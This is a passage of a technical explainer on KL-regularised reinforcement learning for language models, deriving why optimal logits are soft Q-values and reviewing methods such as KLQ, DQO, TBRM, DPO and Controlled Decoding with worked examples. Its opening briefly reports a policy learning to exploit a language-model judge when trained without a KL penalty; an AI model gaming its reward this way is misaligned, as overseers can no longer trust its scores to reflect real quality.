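With the program as judge, the KL penalty did not help. With the language model as judge, the larger policy learned to exploit the judge without the penalty and ended up far worse than it began. The paper's own method, which penalises large gradients instead of the KL, scored higher in all four settings than training with or without the KL penalty.

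Training can need a KL term even when the reward is reliable. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training on questions about space in videos easily collapsed without a KL term, and that β = 0.0001 prevented this. A β this small hardly defines a useful posterior, since a difference of 1 in reward changes the odds between two responses by a factor of e^10,000. The term probably helped by damping the updates.

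Developers of large models differ in how they use the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models trained on rule-based rewards without it, and Kimi among those that kept it for stability. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, but found that the best penalty strength varies by domain and that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics.

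## Why the logits of an optimal policy are soft Q-values

The posterior π* assigns a probability to every complete response, but a language model chooses one token at a time. To reproduce π*, its next-token probabilities must account for everything that could follow. In reinforcement learning, the Q-value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect after taking it. With a KL penalty, the equivalent is the soft Q-value, which is the highest value of reward minus KL penalty that the policy can achieve after choosing a token. Working backward from the end of the response shows that the soft Q-values determine the optimal logits, up to a constant at each prefix.

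### Text generation as a decision process

A Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards. For text, the states are prefixes and the actions are tokens, and appending token a to prefix s gives the new state sa. Each token earns a reward r(s, a), which here excludes the KL penalty. As in PPO-style training, a score for the whole response counts as the reward of the last token. Rewards are not discounted, and the process stops at the end token. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) also forces an end token at the maximum length, so that the probabilities of all responses add up to one.

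Appending a given token to a prefix always produces the same new prefix, and only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix. The possible responses therefore form a tree, and generation never returns to an earlier state. A single backward pass through the tree solves the value equations exactly, whereas in games and robot tasks, where states can recur, solving them usually takes a discount factor below 1 and many rounds of iteration.

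### Solving backwards from the last token

Let V(s) be the soft value of a prefix before the policy chooses the next token, and let V be zero once the response has ended. The soft Q-value of a token is its own reward plus the soft value of the prefix it leads to:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(sa)

At the last token V(sa) is zero, so Q is just the reward. One step earlier, V(sa) is already known, and the same holds all the way back to the prompt. At each prefix, the policy faces a single choice with Q in place of the reward:

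V(s) = max over π(· | s) of Σ_a π(a | s)·Q(s, a) − β·KL( π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s) )

This has the same form as the objective for whole responses, so it has the same kind of solution:

V(s) = β · log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · exp( Q(s, a)/β )

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β )

Together with the formula for Q, these are the soft Bellman equations. *Advantage Matching* (2026) points out that the solution at each prefix is unique because the quantity to maximise is strictly concave. V(s) subtracts the KL at prefix s, which depends on the whole next-token distribution and not on which token the policy draws. Q(s, a) leaves this KL out. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) defines the two functions this way.

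In the running example, β = 1 and the reference model is uniform. If the first token is A, the Q-values for the second token are ln 9 for A and 0 for B, so V = ln( (9 + 1)/2 ) = ln 5. If it is B, both Q-values are 0 and so is V. There is no reward for the first token, so Q(A) = ln 5 and Q(B) = 0, which gives V = ln( (5 + 1)/2 ) = ln 3 at the start. The log-ratios for the first token are then ln 5 − ln 3 ≈ 0.511 for A and 0 − ln 3 ≈ −1.099 for B. Multiplying the reference probability of 1/2 by exp(ln 5 − ln 3) = 5/3 gives a probability of 5/6 for A.

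The exact value network in the earlier PPO example outputs these soft values. Local KL training, which ignores later KL, uses the expected reward of 1.978 instead of Q(A) = 1.609.

The word "soft" refers to how V combines the Q-values. As β approaches zero, V approaches the highest Q-value, and the equations become those of ordinary Q-learning. Richemond and Maginnis (2017) describe this limit in *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q learning*. As β grows, V approaches the average Q-value under the reference model. After a first A, V falls from its limit of 2.197 near β = 0 to 1.857 at β = 1/2, 1.609 at β = 1 and 1.386 at β = 2, and it approaches 1.099 as β grows further.

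Substituting the formula for V into itself, token after token, removes the intermediate values:

V(s) = β · log E[ exp( R/β ) ], where the reference model completes the response from s

R is the total reward from s onward. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the soft value in this form. The formula doesn't involve the optimal policy, so in principle anyone with the reference model and the reward can estimate V by sampling completions. This is hard in practice because the exponential lets rare, high-reward completions dominate the average. In the earlier example, where one of 1,000 second tokens earns 10 and the rest earn nothing, the soft value is 3.14 at β = 1. But a sample of 100 completions misses the rewarded token about 90% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero.

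### Multiplying the tokens back together

The product of the optimal token probabilities along a response is

π*(y_1 | s_1) · … · π*(y_T | s_T) = π_ref(y) · exp( Σ_t [ Q(s_t, y_t) − V(s_t) ] / β )

Each Q(s_t, y_t) equals r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1}), and the next term in the sum subtracts the same V(s_{t+1}). All the intermediate soft values cancel, which leaves

π_ref(y) · exp( ( r(x, y) − V(s_1) ) / β )

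where r(x, y) is the total reward. The soft value of the prompt, V(s_1), is β log Z, so this is the sequence-level posterior. For AA, the two log-ratios are 0.511 and 0.588. They sum to ln 3, and 1/4 × 3 = 0.75, as before.

When the reward arrives only at the end, the same equations imply that β times the log-ratio of every earlier token is V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), the change in soft value that the token causes. Choosing A first raises the soft value from ln 3 to ln 5, and choosing B first lowers it to zero.

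### Two conventions for Q

Papers disagree about where to put the reference model. The equations above keep it separate from the reward. The policy's log-ratio then satisfies

β · log( π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Other papers treat β log π_ref(a | s) as part of the token's reward and replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight β. The objective is the same, because the KL divergence is the average of log π − log π_ref. In that convention,

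Q_tot(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·log π_ref(a | s) + V(sa)

V(s) = β · log Σ_a exp( Q_tot(s, a)/β )

β · log π*(a | s) = Q_tot(s, a) − V(s)

Blondel and colleagues, who set β = 1, derive both versions and call their scores residual logits and total logits. The two Q-values differ by β log π_ref(a | s), but V is the same in both. In the total convention, the policy is an ordinary softmax of Q_tot/β, so the network's logits z satisfy β·z_a = Q_tot(s, a) + c(s), where c(s) is the same for every token at a given prefix.

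The table gives both versions for the running example:

| Prefix and token | Residual Q | β·log(π*/π_ref) | Total Q | β·log π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, A | 1.609 | 0.511 | 0.916 | −0.182 |
| Start, B | 0 | −1.099 | −0.693 | −1.792 |
| After A, A | 2.197 | 0.588 | 1.504 | −0.105 |
| After A, B | 0 | −1.609 | −0.693 | −2.303 |
| After B, either token | 0 | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

At the start, V = ln(2.5 + 0.5) = ln 3 in the total convention, and A has probability 2.5/3 = 5/6. Because the reference model is uniform, the two kinds of Q-value differ by ln 2 everywhere, so this example doesn't show why confusing them is dangerous.

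Suppose instead that the reference model starts with A only 10% of the time and is otherwise unchanged. The residual Q-values at the start are still ln 5 for A and 0 for B, since A still leads to the better continuations. The total Q-values are ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693 for A and ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105 for B, so the optimal policy chooses B with probability 0.64. The logits favour B only because the reference model writes it so often, and reading them as a measure of expected success would wrongly suggest that B is the better token. Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities from the logits shows which token leads to more reward net of later KL.

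*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses the total convention and defines the policy as a softmax at temperature β, so the logits are Q-values. Language models normally sample at temperature 1, so their logits must be multiplied by β to give Q-values. At β = 0.05, a difference of 2 between two logits corresponds to a difference of 0.1 in total Q-value.

Some work on games and robots uses an entropy bonus with no reference policy. Brown and colleagues describe the KL setting as a straightforward generalisation of this one. At every step, an entropy bonus equals a KL penalty against a uniform policy plus a constant, which is β times the log of the number of actions. The constant has no effect if all episodes have the same length. Schulman and colleagues tried both versions of soft Q-learning on Atari games, with only two runs per game. The entropy version seemed to do slightly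 better than standard Q-learning, and the KL version did worse. They attribute this to the constant, because a bonus for every step encourages longer episodes. For a language model with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, the constant is 11.9β per token, so the choice between an entropy bonus and a KL penalty could strongly affect response length.

### What the logits leave undetermined

Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding 100 to both logits after a first A leaves the policy unchanged but raises both Q-values read from that prefix by 100β. The policy therefore determines Q − V but not V. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* likewise notes that log-ratios give differences between action values, and that absolute Q-values also require per-prefix baselines that satisfy the Bellman equations.

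The free constants correspond to different ways of distributing the reward over tokens. Let Φ be any function of the prefix that is zero after the end token, and define

r'(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(sa) − Φ(s)

Adding up r' along a response cancels every Φ except the one at the prompt. The total reward of every response to a prompt therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s_1), and the posterior stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of change, called potential-based reward shaping, preserves the optimal policy in any decision process.

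Three token rewards with the same optimal policy illustrate this:

| Token | Paid at the end | Paid early | Log-ratio as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0 | 1.609 | 0.511 |
| First B | 0 | 0 | −1.099 |
| A after A | 2.197 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| B after A | 0 | −1.609 | −1.609 |
| Either token after B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second column, AA still receives a total reward of ln 9 and the other responses receive nothing. In the last column, every total is ln 3 lower. The soft Q-value of an A after an A is 2.197 when the reward comes at the end and 0.588 in the other two cases, but all three policies are identical. So a per-token log-ratio measures how much a choice improved the policy's prospects, but we can't tell from it when the reward for that choice was given.

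On a tree, shaping accounts for the whole ambiguity. If two token rewards lead to the same policy, their totals can differ only by a constant for each prompt. Adding up their differences along the unique path to each prefix then gives the function Φ that turns one into the other. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) had characterised the matching rewards for general decision processes in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, a field that tries to recover rewards from behaviour. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an explicit formula, which for text with a reference model becomes

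r(s, a) = β · log( π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ) + f(s) − f(sa)

The function f can be any function that is zero after the end token, and it is the soft value V. Choosing the soft values therefore also determines the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where rewards may also differ on events that have zero probability under the optimal policy.

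Cao and colleagues prove that one can recover the reward up to a constant from optimal behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. Discounting helps in the running example because setting γ = 1/2 lowers the odds of a first A to √5 if the reward comes at the end, as calculated earlier, but leaves them at 5 if the reward comes early, as in the table. For language models, it is usually easier to assume that only the complete response earns a reward. The reward is then β times the response's total log-ratio plus V(s_1), so one can tell from the policy which of two responses to the same prompt earns more, and by how much, but not whether one prompt offers more reward than another.

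### Every language model is optimal for some reward

Take any language model π and any reference model that gives every token some probability, choose any β, and define the reward as β·log(π/π_ref). The posterior for this reward is

π_ref(y) · exp( log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ) = π(y)

with Z = 1, so the model is already optimal. This works for a well-trained chatbot and for a network with random parameters. A reference model that receives no training at all is the optimal policy for a reward of zero.

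Rafailov and colleagues state that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, though that reward may not be smooth or well behaved. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) repeat the claim as a formal proposition in *Direct Value Optimization*, a paper on training models with estimated values. The claim is correct, but it holds for good and bad models alike because the reward is derived from the model itself. Reading logits as Q-values is informative only if the reward is fixed independently, for example by a program that checks answers.

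When the reward is fixed, we can test whether a policy's logits are soft Q-values for that reward. At the optimum, r(x, y) minus β times the total log-ratio must be the same for every response to a prompt. In the running example, the local KL gradient from the earlier section fails this test. At its stationary point, the value is 1.046 for AA and AB but 1.414 for BA and BB. The logits there are still exact soft Q-values, but for a different reward that is 0.368 higher for responses starting with A, enough to offset the later KL.

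### From Q-learning to the language model as a Q-function

The link between policies and Q-values is older than language models. Schulman and colleagues credit Ziebart (2010) with showing that the optimal policy under an entropy term is proportional to exp(Q), so methods that train a policy also solve for Q up to a constant. To explain why Q-learning works even though its Q-value estimates are often very inaccurate, they proposed that it may implicitly perform policy-gradient updates.

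A single choice is enough to show the argument. Q-learning fits Q(a) to the observed reward by minimising ½(Q(a) − r)². Write Q as V + β log(π/π_ref), where π is the policy that Q implies, and draw the samples from that policy. The expected gradient of the loss is then

−β · ∇J + (V − J) · ∇V

where J is the expected reward minus the KL penalty. Gradient descent on the loss therefore raises J, exactly as a policy-gradient method does, and at the same time fits V to J.

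When the first token is A and both Q-values for the second token are zero, the policy equals the reference model, V is 0 and J is ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.099. The squared-error gradient is −1.099 for Q(A) and 0 for Q(B). The policy term contributes −0.549 for Q(A) and 0.549 for Q(B), and the value term contributes −0.549 for each, so the two terms sum to the squared-error gradient.

Schulman and colleagues prove the same equality for longer sequences, using targets that sum reward and KL over several steps. The equality holds for expected gradients on samples from the current policy, so individual estimates may still differ in noise. It also fixes the weight of the value error at 1/β relative to the policy term. In their Atari experiments β was 0.01, so the weight was 100 instead of their usual 0.5, and both kinds of method became unstable. After rescaling the gradients, they built a Q-learning method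 whose learning curves closely followed those of A3C, a standard policy-gradient method with a value network.

The same paper contains an early version of the dispute over whether to penalize an action for later KL terms. Schulman and colleagues compare the KL term to a penalty for "mental effort" and object that common policy-gradient code penalizes an action only for its immediate effort. On Atari, including the later penalties gave the same or possibly better results, with three random seeds and settings tuned for the simpler method. These experiments used a uniform reference policy, so they are weak evidence about language models.

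Rafailov and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2024 to resolve a mismatch between PPO-style methods, which optimise token by token, and the usual derivation of DPO, which treats the whole response as one action. They first prove that on a tree each token reward has exactly one optimal Q-function and each Q-function exactly one reward. Given Q, the reward is Q minus β log π_ref minus the soft value of the next prefix. To see why two different rewards cannot share a Q-function, suppose they did, and work back from the end to the first token where the rewards differ. All later rewards are identical, so the next soft value is the same for both. The two Q-values at that token must therefore differ, which contradicts the assumption.

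Each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function, but many Q-functions give the same policy, because adding a constant to all the Q-values at a prefix leaves the token probabilities unchanged. This constant can differ between prefixes. The raw logits therefore determine a unique reward, but the probabilities alone do not.

Because the intermediate soft values cancel, the total reward of a response is V(s_1) plus β times the sum of its log-ratios. DPO models the probability that people prefer one response to another as a logistic function of the difference in total reward, so V(s_1) also cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. The resulting loss is identical to the original DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can represent any token-level reward, up to shaping, and that a trained DPO model always contains the optimal advantages, Q − V, for some reward.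 How close these are to the true reward's advantages depends on the training data. Preferences between complete responses constrain only sums of log-ratios, and with limited data many token-level patterns fit the same comparisons.

*Direct Value Optimization* shows that including β log π_ref in the reward need not affect training. Its equations include this term and start from β log π = Q_tot − V. When the paper substitutes the reward into its loss, the term combines with β log π to give the log-ratio β log(π/π_ref) again.

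### Autoregressive and energy-based models

Blondel and colleagues (December 2025, latest version May 2026) derive the same equations from probability theory. They compare two ways of defining a distribution over responses. An autoregressive model, such as an ordinary language model, normalises its scores at every token, while an energy-based model gives each complete response one score and normalises over all responses at once. The sequence-level posterior is an energy-based model with score r(x, y)/β + log π_ref(y | x).

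Converting the energy-based model involves summing over the last token to get the probability of everything before it, then dividing to get the conditional probability of the last token. Repeating this back to the prompt gives the soft Bellman equations, with V as the log of each sum. This makes the map between token rewards and logits one-to-one, and V at the prompt, V(s_1), equals the log of the energy-based model's normalising constant. The derivative of V(s_1) with respect to a token's reward is the probability that the policy generates the prefix ending in that token. In the running example, a small bonus for a first A raises V(s_1) by 5/6 of the bonus.

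Computing token rewards from the logits along a response takes a number of operations proportional to the vocabulary size times the response length, but the reverse takes a number that grows exponentially with length. This is because each soft value sums over all continuations, so training has to find an approximation to the logits.

#### Equal minima and the error bound

A second theorem concerns ordinary pretraining on examples. If energy-based models and language models can both represent every possible function, they have the same minimum loss, and the map converts one optimum into the other. An energy-based model scores complete responses, so a language model that reaches the minimum has logits that account for all possible continuations, even though it was trained only to predict the next token. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that next-token training is short-sighted and leads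 to planning failures. Blondel and colleagues reply that the objective is sound and that the difficulty is in reaching its minimum.

The third theorem limits the damage from imperfect logits. Let q* be the exact logits and q the model's. Then

KL( π_q ‖ π_{q*} ) ≤ 2T · max |q*(s, a) − q(s, a)|

where T is the maximum length and the maximum runs over all prefixes and tokens. The same bound holds with the two distributions swapped. The proof first shows that changing each logit by at most ε changes a softmax by a KL of at most 2ε, and then adds up the token-level divergences with the chain rule. Since constants at a prefix do not affect the policy, one may remove them before measuring the error.

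The bound is loose when errors are small. In the running example, if every logit for A is 0.1 too high and every logit for B is 0.1 too low, the bound is 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. The actual KL is about 0.005, because KL grows with the square of a small error. For a response of 1,000 tokens with a maximum error of 0.01, the bound is still 20 nats. The maximum also counts errors at prefixes that the model almost never writes.

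Blondel and colleagues combine the bound with a known approximation theorem to show that some transformer can approximate q* as closely as desired, though its internal width has to grow with the vocabulary. The theorem guarantees that such a network exists, but not that training will find it. They also acknowledge that the network's logits must represent both the immediate reward and the value of all possible futures, using only the preceding tokens.

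#### Experiments with very small models

The experiments that checked the theorems used models small enough to allow exact sums over all sequences. One setting had a vocabulary of eight tokens and sequences of length four (4,096 sequences), and the other had a vocabulary of four tokens and sequences of length eight (65,536 sequences). The networks had 3,633 or 76,609 parameters. The autoregressive networks saw only earlier tokens, while the energy-based ones saw the whole sequence.

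Both kinds of model converged to the same loss. Their loss curves also stayed close throughout training, which the theorem does not require. The team then applied the map to the trained energy-based model's scores and compared the result with the language model's logits, after subtracting the average logit at each prefix because the constants are arbitrary. The comparison confirmed that the map converts one set of scores into the other.

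When the target distribution put nearly all its probability on one sequence, the KL still went to zero, but the largest difference between logits did not. When a token's probability is close to zero, a large change in its logit hardly affects the distribution, so a language model can match the posterior almost perfectly and still have badly wrong Q-values for tokens it rarely samples.

These experiments fitted fixed distributions without maximising reward, so they test the map but not the training methods of the earlier sections. According to the plain-language summary for the ICML conference, a model that learns to predict the next word perfectly acts as if it had planned its whole response in advance. The theorem supports this for the probabilities of a perfect model, but it does not establish that a network plans internally. Real models are also far from having a separate adjustable logit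 for every prefix.

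## Using logits as Q-values, and where the reading fails

At the optimum, a language model's logits are its soft Q-values divided by β, up to a constant at each prefix. Several training methods build this identity into their loss functions. Others freeze the model and learn the values separately, or treat a trained model's log-ratios as rewards. All of these methods work with models that have not reached the optimum, so the identity need not hold.

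### Early soft Q-learning for text

Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, treated each token's logit as its Q-value. Their objective had an entropy bonus and no reference model. They wanted to train text generators without good example texts. Policy gradients struggle in this setting because almost every early sample is gibberish and gets zero reward. Ordinary Q-learning is also difficult because each update changes the Q-value of only one token out of a vocabulary of thousands.

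Their solution came from path consistency learning, a method from game control. With an entropy weight of 1 and no discount, the optimal policy satisfies

V(s_t) = r(y) − [ log π(y_t | s_t) + … + log π(y_T | s_T) ]

for every response and every position t. Their loss squares the difference between the two sides. Each log-probability contains the logits of the whole vocabulary, so one sample adjusts all the Q-values at its prefixes. The equation also holds for responses from any source, so they could train on existing texts as well as the model's own samples. They used the method to learn from noisy examples, to write text that fools a classifier, and to find prompts that steer a larger model toward a topic. On these tasks it beat both earlier reinforcement learning methods and specialised ones.

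### KLQ and its relation to PPO

Brown and colleagues adapted the idea to RLHF in KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ). Their network has the usual logits and an added value output v(s), which together define the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = β · log( π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ) + v(s)

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model. The program samples responses from the current policy and fits Q to a target for each token by minimising the squared difference. There is no policy loss, because any change in Q also changes the policy. The target for token t, with no discount, is

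Q_old(s_t, y_t) + δ_t + λ·δ_{t+1} + λ²·δ_{t+2} + …

δ_t = r_t + v(s_{t+1}) − Q_old(s_t, y_t)

where r_t excludes the KL penalty. Substituting the definition of Q gives δ_t = r_t − β·ρ_t + v(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t), which is the one-step surprise in PPO. The target is therefore the old Q-value plus PPO's advantage estimate Â_t. At the first optimisation step, half the squared error has the gradient

−Â_t · ( β·∇log π(y_t | s_t) + ∇v(s_t) )

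This is PPO's policy step, scaled by β, plus its usual step for the value network. The methods differ in later steps on the same batch, where PPO stops changing a token's probability at the clipping limit and KLQ stops when Q reaches its target.

Brown and colleagues also prove that if each round minimises the loss completely, KLQ produces the same policies as a version of PPO with two KL penalties and no clipping. The first penalty keeps the policy near the reference and has weight β. The second keeps it near the previous policy and has weight β(1 − α)/α, where α scales the correction to the old Q-value. Their experiments used α = 1, which makes the second weight zero. Since the equivalent PPO then has nothing to keep the policy near its previous version, the theorem explains little about ordinary PPO's clipped updates.

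In the running example, complete minimisation with λ = 1 takes two rounds to reach π*. The first round starts from the reference model, sets the value of a first A to its average reward, ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.099, and raises the probability of a second A to 0.9. In the second round, the average reward after a first A is 1.978. Subtracting the later KL of 0.368 gives a target of 1.609, which is the exact soft Q-value.

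Brown and colleagues compared KLQ with PPO on summarisation and dialogue, using a one-billion-parameter model and settings tuned for PPO. The two methods reached similar rewards at similar KL. With GPT-4o mini as judge, KLQ's responses won more often than PPO's at every β they tested. This is weak evidence that KLQ is better, because each comparison used only 32 prompts and the confidence intervals were wide.

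### Direct Q-function Optimization

KLQ needs fresh samples. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, use the same definition of Q to learn from a fixed set of responses. Their method, DQO, trains a policy and a separate value network with two squared losses:

policy: ( v(s_t) + β·ρ_t − r_t − G(s_{t+1}) )²

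value: ( v(s_t) − G(s_t) )²

G(s) estimates the soft value of a prefix by blending observed rewards and log-ratios with the value network's predictions, in proportions set by λ. The program treats G as a constant when differentiating. If the whole response is a single action, the method reduces to the earlier Direct Reward Optimization.

The value network's loss is smallest when v equals the average over the data, but the soft value of a policy is an average over that policy's own tokens. These averages can differ when the samples are old, so Ji and colleagues reweight the samples with importance ratios.

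DQO outperformed the baseline methods on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, and adding rewards for intermediate steps improved it further. These extra rewards leave the posterior unchanged only if their total is the same for every response to a given prompt. Otherwise, the further gain may come from a better reward rather than better Q-values.

### Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization

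Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, removed the value network as well. In their method, TBRM, the soft value of a prefix is the log of the sum of its exponentiated logits, V_z(s) = log Σ_a exp(z_a), in units of β. A Bellman residual is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation at one token. TBRM adds up the residuals along a response and squares the total:

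( z(y_1 | s_1) + log π(y_2 | s_2) + … + log π(y_T | s_T) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β )²

The first logit equals log π(y_1 | s_1) + V_z(s_1), so the loss is the same as

( log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + V_z(s_1) − r(y)/β )²

It is zero for every response only when the policy is π* and V_z(s_1) = log Z. In the running example, this requires first-token logits of 0.916 for A and −0.693 for B, which are the total Q-values from the previous section.

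The second form of the loss shows that TBRM depends little on the later logits being Q-values. Those logits enter the loss only through the policy's probabilities, so training does not fix their level at any prefix after the first. On fresh samples, the gradient is a policy gradient for J plus an update to V_z(s_1), which acts as a baseline. TBRM is therefore closer to the policy-gradient methods it competes with than its name suggests.

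The target is also hard to reach because it is so large. Yuan and colleagues set β = 0.002, so if a correct answer has a reward of 1, r/β is 500. For a prompt that the reference model sometimes solves, the first-token logits would have to rise to several hundred for the loss to reach zero.

#### The convergence guarantee

Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM approaches the optimal policy even when the responses come from another policy μ. The theorem assumes that some setting of the network's parameters gives exactly the optimal Q-values. With T for the maximum length, the shortfall in J is at most of order

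√( T · C · ( β²·ε + T²·d/n ) )

where ε is the optimisation error, d measures the size of the model class, and n is the number of responses. C measures how poorly μ covers the policies under consideration. It equals one plus the largest chi-square divergence, at any position, between how often such a policy and μ reach each prefix and token.

This is a major improvement in many decision problems. A bound based on whole trajectories multiplies the probability ratios of all the steps, and the product can grow exponentially with length. The ratio for a state can stay small if many trajectories pass through the same states. In text, only one path leads to each prefix, so C can still grow exponentially with length, as the variance of whole-response importance weights does.

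#### Results and replication

Yuan and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 competition problems. The table gives unweighted averages over their six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

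TBRM scored about one point higher than each baseline at the same number of responses. With one response per prompt, it used a third less GPU memory than PPO and ran 1.3 times as fast.

*Advantage Matching* reports a less favourable replication. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, TBRM averaged 41.0%, compared with 41.2% for Dr. GRPO and 43.2% for the paper's own method. On other base models, TBRM collapsed in every configuration tried. The paper also says that the original results covered only the 7B model, overlooking the 1.5B results in the table. But both original models belong to the same mathematics-trained family, so doubt remains about whether TBRM works on other models.

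*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) builds on TBRM and justifies it with the double-sampling problem, in which an unbiased gradient of a squared residual needs two independent samples of the next state. This is a poor justification for text, because the problem arises only when the next state is random, and in text generation the current state and the chosen token determine the next state.

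### What Rafailov and colleagues tested

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the Q-value reading holds for models trained with DPO. Their experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts.

The first test concerned credit assignment, which means tracing a reward for a whole response to the tokens responsible for it. The test introduced two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing a salary of 38,000 dollars to 250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one, and then computed β times the log-ratio of each token. The values changed mainly at the two errors, although the training data contained only preferences between complete summaries. The evidence is a few hand-picked examples, with no measured error rate.

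The second test concerned search. Suppose a program searches for the continuation with the highest sum of reward, β log π_ref and the soft value of the final prefix. The intermediate soft values cancel, so this sum equals β times the continuation's log-probability under π*, plus a constant. Searching for likely text under the optimal policy is therefore equivalent to searching with a reward and a value function.

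Rafailov and colleagues applied beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial responses at each step. In a GPT-4 evaluation on 256 test prompts, the model's summaries beat the human-preferred summaries 10 to 15% more often with five beams than with one beam. With more beams, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation of a learned reward, which would be consistent with the theory. Running the same search on the reference model would show how much of the effect comes from beam search alone.

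They also explained why the log-ratios of preferred responses often fall during DPO training. The average log-ratio over the reference model's own responses is −KL(π_ref‖π), which drops below zero once the policy moves away from the reference model. In the running example, this average is −0.549 at π*. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred responses first. These responses then resemble its own samples, so their log-ratios fall too, and a negative log-ratio doesn't mean that a response is bad.

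*W2S-AlignTree* (2025) applies the same cancellation to partial responses. It treats β times the summed log-ratio of a partial response as the gain in soft value since the prompt, and uses this score to guide a tree search.

### Decoding with a separate value function

A program can also leave the language model unchanged and adjust its next-token probabilities with a separate value function. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a second network to score prefixes and sample each token a from

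π_ref(a | s) · exp( U(sa)/β ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one

where U(sa) is the expected reward if the reference model completes the response. Estimating U is easy: sample completions from the reference model and fit the network to their rewards. A variant keeps the best of several sampled blocks of tokens at a time. It reached the same reward as choosing the best of K complete responses, with up to ten times fewer samples.

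To produce the posterior, U would have to equal the soft value V(sa), which is β times the log of the average of exp(r/β) over the same completions. In the running example, U is ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.099 after a first A and 0 after a first B. The odds of a first A are then exp(1.099) = 3, so its probability is 0.75 instead of 0.833. The second token's distribution is correct because that token ends the response. AA therefore has probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 instead of 0.750. The objective J is 1.076, compared with 1.099 for π*.

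Mudgal and colleagues prove that their policy is optimal for an objective defined one token at a time. This objective assumes that the reference model writes everything after the current token, although the adjusted policy actually does. They acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than the sequence-level one.

The error has a simple form. Applying the identity for J from the first section to the reference model itself gives

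V(s) − U(s) = β · KL(π_ref‖π*), for completions of s

U therefore never exceeds V, and it is furthest below V at prefixes where π* differs most from the reference. After a first A, the difference between V and U is 0.511. A larger difference can reverse the ranking of two tokens. In the earlier example with 1,000 possible second tokens, one of which earns 10, V after an A is 3.14 but U is 0.01. If every response starting with B earned 2, π* would start with A 76% of the time, and Controlled Decoding would do so 12% of the time.

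Controlled Decoding can also be too greedy. Suppose right answers earn 1, β = 0.1, and the reference model reaches a right answer 50% of the time after one token and 1% of the time after another. If both tokens are equally likely under the reference, the posterior odds of the first over the second are about 50 to 1, the ratio of the two success rates. Under Controlled Decoding, the odds are exp(0.49/0.1) ≈ 134 to 1. As β shrinks, the posterior odds stay near 50 to 1, while the Controlled Decoding odds grow without limit.

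#### Learning the soft value

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, correct the formula by learning the distribution of the reference model's final reward at each prefix instead of its mean. The soft value for any β then follows from the distribution. For right-or-wrong rewards one number is enough, the probability p that the reference model reaches a right answer:

V(s) = β · log( 1 − p + p·exp(1/β) )

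To make its estimates accurate on the partial responses the guided policy produces, Q♯ has that policy write the start of a response and the reference model finish it. On GSM8K, Q♯ had higher accuracy and lower KL than Controlled Decoding. In the experiments, a value network with 1 billion parameters could guide a model with 70 billion.

Another test used the star graph, a puzzle in which d paths lead out from a central node and the model must write the one that reaches a given goal. A pretrained model picks the first step at random and succeeds 1/d of the time. REINFORCE never improved on this, while Q♯ reached nearly perfect accuracy. Controlled Decoding did about as well as Q♯, so Q♯'s correct formula gave no advantage here. This is unsurprising because, with right-or-wrong rewards, U and V both increase with p, so they rank next tokens identically when the reference model gives them equal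 probability.

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness. A value network trained only on the reference model's responses may be inaccurate on the better responses that guidance produces, so the method collects new responses with the guided policy and retrains the network. But the new target is still the plain reward, without the KL penalty for guidance. In the running example, if the reference stays fixed, the value of a first A is 1.099 in the first round and 0.9·ln 9 ≈ 1.978 in the second, which is above the correct 1.609. Subtracting the later KL of 0.368, as KLQ does, would correct it.

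### Logit gaps in the running example

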